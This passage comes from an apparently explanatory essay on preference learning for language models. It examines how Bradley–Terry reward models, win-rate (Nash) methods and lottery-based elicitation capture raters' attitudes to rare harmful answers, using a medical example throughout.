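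Even when raters strongly prefer G to M, a developer can avoid the flat part by having them compare neighboring responses on a ladder from M to H, instead of comparing M with H directly. With 1,000 comparisons for each of the 19 rungs and another 1,000 for G against M, the estimated ratio of the two steps would be about 19, give or take 1 from ordinary sampling error. A developer could easily collect these 20,000 comparisons, whereas the direct method would need trillions.

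The ladder removes the question about frequency but raises another about what its rungs measure. A pharmacist and a layperson might be equally unwilling to risk a harmful answer, but the pharmacist can easily tell a bad drug recommendation from a slightly worse one, while the layperson has to guess. Since each rung is the difference that a rater detects 80% of the time, the pharmacist's ladder from M down to H has many small rungs and the layperson's has a few large ones. If they hesitate equally between G and M, the method assigns the pharmacist a higher utility for M. The pharmacist therefore appears more cautious, although the two differ only in knowledge.

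Similar responses cause the same problem even with a single rater. Two answers may be identical except that one recommends a slightly higher overdose. Anyone who notices the difference will choose the lower dose every time, so the formula assigns the two answers enormously different values.

### One label per pair, and many raters

All these calculations use frequencies, but many preference datasets record only one choice for each pair of responses. Skalse and colleagues caution that their results about noisy choices depend on sampling every pair many times, and on the exact form of the noise. With one label per pair, a reward model can estimate a frequency only by treating similar pairs as repetitions. Suppose that detailed answers beat cautious ones in 80 of 100 such pairs. The fitted gap is 1.39 whether raters hesitated over every pair or found the detailed answer clearly better in 80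 cases and clearly worse in 20, in ways that the reward model couldn't detect.

Pooling different people's answers has the same effect. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. Its example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

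As in Aouad and colleagues' example of a majority with mild preferences and a strongly affected minority, the fitted utilities favor the majority's preference. If 80% of users would rather not read about the grant and everyone answers consistently, 80% of choices go against it. Bradley–Terry treats this figure as a measure of hesitation, but none of these users hesitate, so it reflects only the sizes of the two groups.

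Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when a dataset has hidden context, a standard Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. If each rater's choices are perfectly consistent, this score reflects a response's average position in the raters' rankings. A response that everyone ranks last therefore gets the same score whether it wastes a minute or kills someone. They note that Borda count tends to give extreme utilities too little weight compared with an average of utilities, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

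If the differences between people act like the same random noise on every response, a model fitted to their pooled comparisons ranks responses by average utility. But this gives only the right order, and a choice between R and S also depends on the size of the gaps in average utility. The condition is also likely to fail when some responses are far more divisive than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without this condition, no algorithm can always recover even this ranking from comparisons, no matter how many it gets.

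They tested for the problem on a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They then used the fitted reward models to score a safe and a harmful reply to each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot misbehave. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgments.

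As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a spread of utilities for each response instead of one number. One such model ranked the harmful reply higher 32% of the time when it used the average of this spread, and 13% when it used a pessimistic value near the bottom. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66% either way. The researchers call using the pessimistic value risk aversion, but the spread comes from conflicting labels, not from chance in what a chatbot will write. They also chose the degree of pessimism themselves, because nothing in the comparisons determined it.

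### Response times as a further signal

People make close choices more slowly and less consistently. Even if a rater picks M over H every time, their response time may show how strongly they prefer M, and a computer can easily record it.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that without some assumption about noise, choice frequencies don't even reveal which of two options a person prefers. Suppose x seems better than y to someone by 1 unit 70% of the time, and y seems better by 5 units the rest of the time. This person usually chooses x, although y seems better by 0.8 units on average. Response times can expose such a case, because the choices of y would be unusually fast.

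Their test compares how quickly a person makes each choice. The data pass if, for every time limit, the share of y choices made within the limit is at most p/(1 − p) times the share of x choices made within it, where p is the probability that the person chooses x. When p is 0.7, this factor is 2.33. If the data pass, x is at least as good as y on average, whatever the shape of the noise. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two options is further below a third. Neither result gives the ratio of two gaps, and a developer needs that ratio to choose between R and S.

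To get ratios, researchers use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which treats a decision as a random walk with a trend. The walk starts midway between two thresholds, one for each option, and the person chooses when it reaches either one. The trend is the difference in utility, so a larger difference leads to faster and more consistent choices. Without response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) averages the choices, counted as +1 or −1, and divides by the average response time. In the drift-diffusion model, this ratio is proportional to the difference in utility, and it keeps growing with that difference even after choices have become unanimous.

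In theory, that would solve the problem of severe outcomes. Suppose raters choose G over M 80% of the time and deliberate for 20 seconds on average. The model then predicts an average deliberation time for M against H of 3.7 seconds if the utility of M is 0.90, 1.8 seconds if it is 0.95, and 0.7 seconds if it is 0.98. These differences are large enough to measure, whereas choices that occur a few times in a trillion are too rare to count.

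In practice, raters first have to read two medical answers, which may take a minute or more depending on length, difficulty and interruptions, so a difference of one second would be hard to detect. The drift-diffusion model also has the same scale problem as Bradley–Terry, because it requires assuming that the trend equals a difference in utility and not, say, a difference in the logarithm of utility.

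Response times look more promising for pooled raters. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study anonymous raters who each make a single choice. They weight each choice according to how long it took, and prove that the weighted average approaches the population's true average preference as the data grow. In the college example, a few very quick choices in favor of the grant could outweigh many slow ones against it. On simulated data and on real choices between payments at different times, the method did about as well as one given the thresholds in advance. A method that used only the choices stopped improving once its error reached a fixed level.

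The proof requires all raters to share the same thresholds. If some people are hastier than others, their quick answers will look like strong preferences, although Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for this and for reading time. They also note that the standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a rough sign of how strong a preference is, without estimating their full distribution.

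### Where economists put the noise

Economists have long estimated attitudes to risk from inconsistent choices. They usually ask people about gambles, which should make the task easier, but their results still depend heavily on what they assume about noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study from 2000 that analyzed one dataset in two ways. The data favored alternatives to expected utility when the analysts assumed equal noise in all choices, but those alternatives did no better than expected utility when the analysts allowed the noise to vary.

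Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, found a more basic fault in the standard method, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the expected utilities of gambles. In one of their examples, people choose between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use a common measure of risk aversion that is 0 for someone who cares only about the average payoff. People below 0.19 prefer the gamble, and people above it prefer the $5.

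A more risk-averse person should be less likely to choose the gamble. Under the standard method, the probability of choosing it falls from 87% at a risk aversion of 0 to 22% at 0.75, but then rises to 33% at 2. This happens because higher risk aversion makes this family of utility functions flatter at most payoffs, which shrinks the difference in utility between the two options. The formula treats the smaller difference as near-indifference, even though the person's preference for the safe option has become stronger in every other sense.

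Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier than the other, under the two families of utility functions that economists use most. The same choice frequency can then correspond to two different levels of risk aversion. In data from 253 people, the standard method estimated an average risk aversion of 0.66, while a method without this flaw estimated 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

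Their remedy is to let the person's risk aversion vary randomly from one choice to the next, instead of adding random errors to the utility of each option. Someone who is close to indifferent between the $5 and the gamble will then sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, and a more risk-averse person is always less likely to choose the gamble.

This remedy undercuts the attempt to learn about risk from single outcomes. $10 is better than $5 whatever a person's risk aversion, so fluctuations in risk aversion never make anyone choose the $5, and they would never make a rater choose H over M. People do sometimes choose the worse of two sure outcomes, so some of their mistakes must have another source, such as inattention or trouble telling two answers apart. But these mistakes reveal a person's attitude to risk only if their frequency depends on differences in the same utility that governs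 gambles, and choices between sure outcomes can't test whether it does.

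## Ranking models by how often they win

The methods described so far try to recover utilities from comparisons and then average them. Some researchers argue that a developer can compare two policies without estimating utilities. A rater judges many pairs of responses, one from each policy. They would call the policy whose responses win more than half the time the better one. This rule needs only choices between single responses, so if it is right, the spacing of utilities doesn't matter.

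### How the contest works

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define the preference between two policies this way. Write P(y over z) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response z, and A(y) for the probability that policy A gives y. For a single prompt,

win rate of A against B = sum over all responses y and z of A(y) × B(z) × P(y over z)

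A tie counts as half a win, and when there are many prompts, the developer averages the win rate over them. The formula is linear in each policy, so if a policy follows A half the time and C the other half, its win rate against B is halfway between A's and C's.

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates P directly. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any rival. This is equivalent to a game in which two players each choose a policy and their scores are the policies' win rates against each other. The two scores add up to 1, and a 1928 theorem by von Neumann guarantees that some policy loses to no rival more than half the time. If both players choose such a policy, neither can gain by switching, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. For training, Munos and colleagues add the usual penalty for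 moving away from the starting model.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the solution to the game without the penalty is a maximal lottery, a concept voting theorists have known since the 1960s. A maximal lottery is a random choice among options that does at least as well as any other random choice when voters compare the results in pairs.

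### Why its supporters prefer it

The rule doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula or any other link function. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), link functions have the decisive disadvantage of ruling out cycles, which may occur in real feedback. Suppose Ana ranks three colors red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. No set of rewards can reproduce these majorities. The maximal lottery picks each color a third of the time.

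Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on copies of Gemma 2, a small Google language model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons per experiment. Copies trained with a method from the Nash family learned to name each color about a third of the time, while those trained with standard RLHF settled on green.

They also tested whether training follows the majority's preference. Two people rank the colors red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue wins every pairwise vote by three to two. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard RLHF ranks options by Borda count, which gives red 7 points and blue 6. The RLHF model almost always answered red, while the Nash-style model almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green, which nobody ranked first, the RLHF model switched to blue.

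Like standard RLHF, Nash learning can leave a minority with nothing. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if there is no penalty, even a bare majority gets its favorite of two responses every time. The win rate treats a policy's random draws like voters, so a bad response that appears 5% of the time is outnumbered by the other 95%.

### The attitude to risk inside the win rate

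If raters always choose the better response, R beats S 95% of the time, because G beats M and M beats H. This figure doesn't depend on how harmful H is. R would still rank above S even if it gave more harmful answers in place of excellent ones, as long as H made up less than half of its responses. Ranking by win rate therefore treats M as equal to an even chance of G and H. For someone who follows expected utility, that means a utility of 0.5 for M, far below the break-even point of 0.95.

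When raters are noisy, ranking models by wins can give a different result from ranking them by average reward. Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula holds, raters choose G over M 80% of the time, and M has a utility of 0.98. R's average reward is then about 2.1 below S's, so a developer who somehow knew the true rewards would choose S. But R beats S 76% of the time. Munos and colleagues note that maximizing reward can conflict with maximizing wins even when the formula holds exactly, and they consider this a drawback of using rewards. In the medical example, though, the conflict arises because H's reward reflects how bad H is, while its win rate against M can't fall below zero.

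Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, offer the most ambitious argument for win rates. They prove that a win rate is the only evaluation that meets two conditions:

- When both models always give one fixed response, a model's score rises with the probability that its response beats the other.
- When responses, rivals or prompts vary, the score is an average weighted by how often each occurs.

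The second condition assumes the linearity that makes averages appropriate. The theorem also permits scores other than the ordinary win rate, because the developer may first apply any increasing function h to each probability of winning. With consistent raters and S as the rival, G then scores h(1), M scores h(0.5) and H scores h(0). If h(1) is 1 and h(0) is 0, h(0.5) serves as the utility of M. The ordinary win rate sets h(0.5) to 0.5, but a function that sets it to 0.98 also satisfies the theorem and makes S the better policy. The theorem, like a ranking, therefore does not determine the utility of M.

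Zhang and Ranganath see no obvious reason to consider only the ordinary win rate. They show that under Bradley–Terry every choice of h leads to the same optimal model. But that model gives the best response every time, so the result doesn't help a developer who has to choose between R and S.

### What a person would have to prefer

Economists have asked what someone's preferences would look like if they really ranked lotteries by the likelier winner. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, derives this preference from four axioms:

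- Solvability: if a person prefers one lottery to a second and the second to a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second.
- Convexity: mixing preserves preferences, so someone who prefers a lottery to each of two others also prefers it to any mixture of those two.
- Symmetry: this technical condition reflects the idea that one lottery's advantage over another equals the other's disadvantage.
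- Fanning-in: a person becomes more willing to take risks as the best outcome approaches certainty, and less willing as the worst does.

Transitivity and independence, two of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, are missing from the list. In an earlier working-paper version, Blavatskyy calls fanning-in arguably the least intuitive of the axioms. That version also shows that with three outcomes, the preference amounts to ranking lotteries by

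(1 − chance of the worst outcome) / (1 + chance of the middle outcome)

S scores 0.5 and R scores 0.95. Nothing in the formula varies from person to person, so everyone who ranks G above M above H must have the same attitude to risk.

This attitude toward risk is also strange. If one policy gives G 90% of the time and M 10%, and another gives G 92% and H 8%, the first scores 0.91 and the second 0.92. In direct contests the second wins 9.2% of the time, loses 8.0% and ties otherwise. The rule therefore ranks the second policy higher, even though it replaces ten cautious answers in every hundred with two excellent ones and eight harmful ones. The rival's answer is nearly always G, and M loses to G as surely as H does. Under expected utility, only someone who values M below 0.2 would accept that trade. The contest with S implied a value of 0.5, so no single utility for M can reproduce the rule.

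Blavatskyy reports experiments in which people chose the gamble more likely to win, but describes this as a rule of thumb for gambles with similar average payoffs. If H is deadly, R and S do not have similar average payoffs.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to ordinary win rates on similar grounds, since a policy with occasional catastrophes can win as often as one without any. They replace some of the averages in Nash learning with risk measures from finance, which give bad results extra weight. In their experiments, this improved safety without significantly lowering the win rate. But their main version applies the risk measure to variation in the rival's responses. S always gives the same response, so R still scores 0.95 against it. The measure also uses probabilities of winning, which don't record how harmful a losing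 response is. And the developer chooses how much extra weight to give bad results.

### Three dice that beat each other in a circle

With four or more outcomes, the rule can produce cycles even if every rater has the same consistent ranking. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example that works as three five-sided dice. We can turn it into a medical example by adding a response V, which is vague but harmless and ranks between M and H, and letting 4 stand for G, 3 for M, 2 for V and 1 for H.

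| Die | Faces | Equivalent policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Always V |
| Black | 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 | G 40%, H 60% |
| Gray | 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 | M 60%, H 40% |

White beats black 60% of the time, whenever black shows a 1. Gray beats white 60% of the time, whenever gray shows a 3. Of the 25 equally likely combinations of black and gray, black wins ten, gray wins nine and six are ties. So white beats black, black beats gray, and gray beats white. A developer who tested each new version only against the last could move from white to gray to black and back to white, with a win at every step.

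Brandl and Brandt don't regard such cycles as irrational. They argue that transitivity matters mainly because it ensures that some option is at least as good as every other, and that a mixture of options can fill that role here. For the dice, the mixture rolls white one time in eleven and black and gray five times in eleven each. Against this mixture, none of the three dice wins more often than it loses. But used as a policy, the mixture gives the harmful answer 45% of the time, even though another available policy never does. These policies are far worse than any real chatbot, but they show that an unbeatable win rate offers little protection against harmful answers.

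### Whether people judge mixtures by averaging

The win-rate formula assumes that a mixture of two policies is worth the average of their separate values. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) calls this a strong hypothesis about how people evaluate distributions. In its example, one self-driving policy is comfortable, another is fast, and 60% of people prefer the comfortable one. The formula implies that an equal mixture of the two should win 45% of the time against the comfortable policy. Yet a majority might prefer the mixture to either policy alone, because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed.

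One proposal is to ask people to compare policies on each criterion separately and to assume linearity only within a criterion. The developer then sets a target, such as winning at least 40% of comparisons on comfort and 40% on speed against every rival. If no policy meets the target, the method selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest, called a Blackwell winner.

To test this, they had 50 people compare five driving policies overall and on five criteria, including predictability and collision risk. One policy beat all the others overall. The researchers then computed two mixtures from the separate criteria and showed them to 41 people. The overall winner beat one mixture, with 71% preferring it, but lost to the other, which 66% preferred. If people were evenly split, that 66% result would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or about 6% allowing for the two attempts, so the evidence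 is modest.

The study is also hard to apply to chatbots. A chatbot that mixes S and R gives each user one whole answer, but the simulated car drew a new policy from the mixture every 18 time steps, so one ride could combine several driving styles. People who liked the result may have liked the blended ride itself rather than a chance of getting one style or another.

Separate criteria would at least make the harmful answers visible. If raters judge G and M equally safe, R's win rate against S on safety is 47.5%, so R would meet a target of 47% but not one of 48%. But the comparisons don't show which target is right, and the win rate stays at 47.5% however dangerous H is.

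### The defense that it is a voting procedure

Supporters can reply that the rule is meant to be a fair way for a group to choose when its members disagree, not a description of anyone's attitude to risk. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) supports this view by showing that maximal lotteries follow from two conditions on how a group's rankings lead to a choice. If two groups separately reach the same result, merging them must not change it, and nobody should be able to manipulate the result by adding near-copies of existing options.

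Under this defense, the winning policy may not be the one people prefer. Suppose M has a utility of 0.98 for every rater. They all rank the three responses the same way and would all choose S over R, so there is no disagreement for a vote to settle. The rule still selects R if S and R are the only policies available.

Brandl and Brandt's theorem avoids this conflict by restricting individual preferences. They require that a group never reject a unanimous preference between lotteries, that its choice among some options not depend on views about other options, and that everyone's vote count equally. When people may rank outcomes in any order, comparing lotteries by win rate is the only method that meets these conditions, but the theorem assumes that each person also prefers the lottery more likely to win. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that such preferences can't reflect how strongly someone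 prefers one outcome to another. They prove that if people follow expected utility instead, the conditions can be met only when each person sorts outcomes into two levels, which rules out a middle outcome like M.

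## Asking raters about lotteries

The methods so far use an added assumption to infer attitudes to risk from choices between finished responses. A developer could instead ask raters to choose between policies with stated odds. If people maximize expected utility, such choices determine their utilities except for the zero and the unit. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that even an assistant that books restaurants needs information about its user's attitude to risk, as well as the user's favorite restaurants and the odds of getting a table. Whitfill and Slocum list ratings derived from lottery choices as future work.

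A developer who only has to choose between S and R can describe both policies to raters, including R's 5% chance of the harmful answer, and ask which they prefer. Measuring utilities becomes worthwhile when there are many candidate policies, because the developer can then rank them all without asking about each pair.

### Standard gambles, certainty equivalents and price lists

Decision researchers call the method of varying p until a person is indifferent the standard gamble. In practice, the experimenter halves the range of possible answers with each question. A rater who values M at 0.98 would respond like this:

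1. Offered M for certain or a gamble with a 50% chance of G and a 50% chance of H, the rater takes M, so its utility is above 0.5.
2. The experimenter raises the chance of G to 75%, halfway through the remaining range. The rater takes M again.
3. The rater also takes M when the chance of G is 87.5%, 93.8% and 96.9%, accepts the gamble at 98.4%, and refuses it at 97.7%.

These seven answers place the utility of M between 0.977 and 0.984. The fifth answer already determines the choice between S and R, because someone who refuses a 96.9% chance of G will also refuse a 95% chance.

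Every other response between G and H needs its own gamble. With ten responses to a prompt, eight lie between the best and the worst, so a rater would have to answer 56 questions.

A certainty equivalent comes from the reverse procedure, which keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure outcome. A rater might consider an even chance of G and H, then search a ranked list of responses for one that is exactly as good as the gamble. That response has a utility of 0.5. An even chance of G and that response leads to one with a utility of 0.75, and so on. The rater only has to consider 50–50 odds, but the developer needs a list with a match at every step. This is easy with money, because any sum can serve as the match. But there may be no response at the required point between an answer that harms a patient and one that only leaves part of the question open.

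A price list puts a series of gambles on one page, and the experimenter looks for the row where a person switches from the safe option to the risky one. The best-known example is in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. The safe option paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky option paid $3.85 or $0.10. In each row, both options had the same chance of paying the higher amount, and this chance rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth.

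| Row | Chance of the higher payoff | Average payoff, safe option | Average payoff, risky option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Someone who cares only about the average payoff chooses the safe option in the first four rows and the risky one in the rest. About two thirds of Holt and Laury's subjects chose the safe option more than four times, which counts as risk-averse. About a quarter chose it exactly four times, and fewer than one in ten chose it less often.

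The switching row measures a ratio of two utility steps, just like the choice between S and R. The risky option is better if

p × (utility of $3.85 − utility of $2.00) > (1 − p) × (utility of $1.60 − utility of $0.10)

where p is the chance of the higher payoff. Someone who switches between rows 6 and 7 therefore values the lower step at between 1.5 and 2.3 times the upper one, although the lower step is smaller in dollars.

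Each row of a price list for the medical prompt would offer a choice between M for certain and a chance of G, with that chance increasing from row to row. The rows would have to be close together where the chance of G is high. If they were ten percentage points apart, everyone who values M above 0.90 would switch only in the last row, where G is certain, and the list couldn't separate the raters who prefer R from those who prefer S.

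### Questions that link prompts

These procedures place G, M and H on a single scale, but Whitfill and Slocum's analysis implies that they don't show how large that scale is relative to another prompt's. Doubling the rewards on the medical prompt alone can change which model is better, even though every choice between gambles within that prompt stays the same.

Some questions therefore have to trade a risk on one prompt against a benefit on another. Take the request to polish a letter, and suppose a model can return either a polished letter or a clumsy one. Ask the rater to choose between two assistants, each of which will answer both prompts once:

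- The first always gives G on the medical prompt and always returns a clumsy letter.
- The second always returns a polished letter, but on the medical prompt it gives H with probability q and G otherwise.

Let k be the value of the step from H to G, measured in units of the step from a clumsy letter to a polished one. The second assistant gains 1 on the letter and loses q × k on the medical prompt, so the rater is indifferent when k = 1/q.

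Now suppose a developer has two versions of a model. The careful version gives G 99% of the time and H 1%, and polishes the letter well 60% of the time. The fluent version gives G 98% of the time and H 2%, and polishes the letter well 90% of the time. Two raters who agree about every gamble within each prompt can still disagree about these versions:

| | First rater | Second rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
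| Value of q at which the rater is indifferent | 2% | 10% |
| Step from H to G, in letter steps (k) | 50 | 10 |
| Careful version's advantage on the medical prompt (0.01 × k) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Fluent version's advantage on the letter | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Better version | Careful | Fluent |

The table assumes that users send the two prompts equally often. If they send the letter nine times as often, the fluent version's advantage grows to 2.70 for each medical question, and that version is better for both raters. A rater doesn't need to know these frequencies, because the developer can measure them and multiply.

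Linking every prompt to one reference prompt requires one such gamble for each of the other prompts. With 1,000 prompts, ten responses to each, and seven answers per gamble, a rater would have to answer about 63,000 questions, only about 7,000 of which would link prompts. Users send far more than 1,000 different prompts, so a developer would have to ask about a small sample and train a reward model to generalize from it.

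In one experiment, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to choose between pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Raters weighed the prompts against each other in making these choices, but the experiment tested willingness-to-pay ratings and didn't use gambles with varying odds to measure utilities.

### Decisions people already make under uncertainty

A developer might observe people whose work already involves risk instead of asking raters about gambles. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an emergency-room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can err by treating someone who isn't having a heart attack or by failing to treat someone who is. If the first mistake carries a loss of c and the second a loss of 1 − c, a doctor who minimizes expected loss treats every patient whose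 probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor whose threshold is 5% therefore regards a missed heart attack as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Decisions that involve no uncertainty can't reveal this ratio. Every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and sends home one who certainly isn't, whatever the value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that without uncertainty, no method can reliably estimate c, however many decisions it observes. Similarly, raters with different attitudes to risk all choose M over H when they compare realized responses.

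With uncertainty, the number of decisions needed depends on how many cases fall close to the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell show that c can be estimated to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, from

ln(2/δ) / (d × ε) decisions

where d is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If patients' probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, d would be 1, and 369 decisions would determine c to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold were a tenth as common, it would take 3,689. No method can do better by more than a constant factor.

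Raters could produce similar data for chatbots. A rater would see a detailed draft answer with an estimate of the chance that it is harmful, and decide whether to send it or replace it with M. A rater who replaces drafts only when the chance exceeds 2% has a utility of 0.98 for M.

Laidlaw and Russell suggest that observed decisions may be more accurate than answers to questions about abstract gambles, because people often treat risks they read about differently from risks they have experienced. But their method assumes that the analyst knows the true probability in each case and that the person minimizes expected cost. They relax the assumption of perfect judgment only by allowing the person to ignore some of the evidence, as when a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. The number of decisions needed hardly changes if the analyst knows which evidence the doctor uses, but otherwise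 it can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Close choices and response errors

Lotteries near a rater's point of indifference are the most informative, but they are also the hardest to decide on, and the rater may answer differently the next day. Offering a 50% chance of the harmful answer is nearly useless, because almost everyone will refuse.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, build such errors into the measurement. They cite evidence that people's choices between gambles are about 75–85% consistent on average. Their model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to lotteries, replacing each reward with the lottery's expected utility divided by σ, which measures how noisy the person's choices are. The statistical information in a question is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of one of the two answers,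 so it is greatest when P is 50%. A question that someone would answer the same way 95% of the time provides only about a fifth as much. Close choices are therefore still the best ones to ask about, but the answers are unreliable, so the developer has to ask repeatedly.

In the medical example, suppose M has a utility of 0.95 and raters choose G over M 80% of the time. Then σ is 0.036, and about 50 gambles near the point of indifference would determine the utility of M to within about 0.01. About 800 would match the precision that the ladder of intermediate responses reached with 20,000 comparisons. If gambles confuse raters more than pairs of answers do, σ will be larger, and the number of gambles needed grows with the square of σ.

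Utilities estimated from gambles also depend less on the exact form of the raters' errors. If an indifferent rater is equally likely to choose either option, the utility of M is the chance of G at which the rater accepts the gamble half the time, whatever the link function. The link function mainly affects how many questions the developer needs, whereas in comparisons of realized responses it determines the estimated utilities themselves.

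Chen and Liu estimate a whole utility function over money as well as σ. They assume that people follow expected utility with errors of this form, and that utility rises with money at a decreasing rate, so the person is risk-averse. If the questions are varied enough, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to √(N/K), where N is the number of different payoffs and K is the number of questions. Repeating the same few questions may leave an error that never disappears, so they recommend that each new question compare outcomes in a way that earlier ones haven't. They tested the method on a simulated decision-maker choosing investments.

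The method has two limitations for chatbot replies. Medical answers have no natural units, so "a decreasing rate" has no meaning for them, although the method can also run on the weaker assumption that better outcomes have higher utility. The guarantee also becomes extremely weak when the worst outcome is severe, because its constant grows exponentially with the range of utilities divided by σ. That ratio is about 28 in the medical example, so the guarantee would require more than 10⁴⁸ questions. The calculation above shows that a well-chosen set of gambles would need far fewer, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

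### Choosing questions when answers are exact

If raters never made mistakes, a developer could choose questions more aggressively. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, treat the utility functions that fit a person's answers so far as a region in space. Each new answer cuts off part of the region. Their algorithm works in rounds:

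1. Find the smallest ball that contains the region.
2. Choose a set of cuts through its center, all at right angles to each other.
3. For each cut, construct two lotteries between which a person would be indifferent exactly if their utility function lay on the cut.
4. Ask the person to choose between the lotteries, and keep the part of the region that fits the answer.

The researchers assume expected utility and error-free answers. For a utility function made of N straight segments, they prove an upper bound on the maximum error that is multiplied by √((N − 2)/(N − 1)) after each round of N − 1 questions. Shrinking this bound tenfold takes 36 questions with four segments and 360 with ten, though the method usually converges faster than the bound implies. They test the method on simulated people whose utility functions they know.

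The questions would be difficult for real people. In one example with payoffs from 0 to 4, the first question offers a choice between these two lotteries:

- a 24.9% chance of 0 and a 75.1% chance of 0.5
- a 75.1% chance of 0, a 24.6% chance of 1.5 and a 0.3% chance of 2.5

A single wrong answer can also rule out the part of the region that contains the person's true utility function, and later questions can't restore it. If people give the same answer 80% of the time when a choice between gambles is repeated, and errors are independent and equally likely on every question, each answer has about an 11% chance of being wrong. The chance of answering 36 questions without a mistake is then about 1%. Chen and Liu's approach is more realistic in this respect because later answers can outweigh an earlier mistake.

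### Small probabilities and hypothetical harm

For severe outcomes, the useful questions involve small probabilities. We can distinguish a utility of 0.98 from one of 0.99 only if raters react differently to a 1% and a 2% chance of the harmful answer. Many people give small probabilities more weight than expected utility allows, which makes M look better than it is. Describing the odds as 10 or 20 patients in 1,000 might make the difference easier to grasp, but it could also lead raters to think about how to distribute harm among patients rather than about the risk to one patient.

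A developer can keep the odds moderate by measuring M in two stages, with the vague but harmless answer V as a stepping stone. Suppose a rater finds V as good as a 90% chance of G and a 10% chance of H, and finds M as good as an 80% chance of G and a 20% chance of V. Then

utility of M = 0.90 + 0.80 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.98

An error of five percentage points in the first answer changes the result by 0.01, and the same error in the second changes it by 0.005. The calculation relies on the independence axiom because it replaces V with an equally good gamble. A more severe H would need more stages, each with its own intermediate outcome.

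Experimenters can't give raters harmful medical answers to make the stakes real, so the lotteries have to be hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum, who also relied on hypothetical questions, cite a frequent finding in experimental economics that people's stated willingness to pay doesn't differ greatly from what they pay when money is at stake. But Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that hypothetical choices between gambles don't predict actual ones, and they describe inconsistencies between methods of measuring attitudes to risk. Holt and Laury found that people became much more cautious when payoffs were multiplied by 20 or more and paid in cash, but that their choices hardly changed when the larger payoffs were hypothetical. If the same applies to medical answers, raters will accept hypothetical gambles that they would refuse for themselves or their patients.

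### Accepting or rejecting mixtures of versions

Another approach is to ask whether a lottery is acceptable, without comparing it with anything. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) applies this to a developer who randomly assigns each conversation to one of several versions of a chatbot. In the paper's example, a cautious version gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts but refuses 15% of harmless requests, while a permissive version gives harmful replies to 0.9% and refuses 3%. A safety team will accept at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a customer will accept at most 10% refusals. Neither version meets both limits, but sending 55% of conversations to the cautious version and the rest to the permissive one does, with 0.46% harmful replies and 9.6% refusals.

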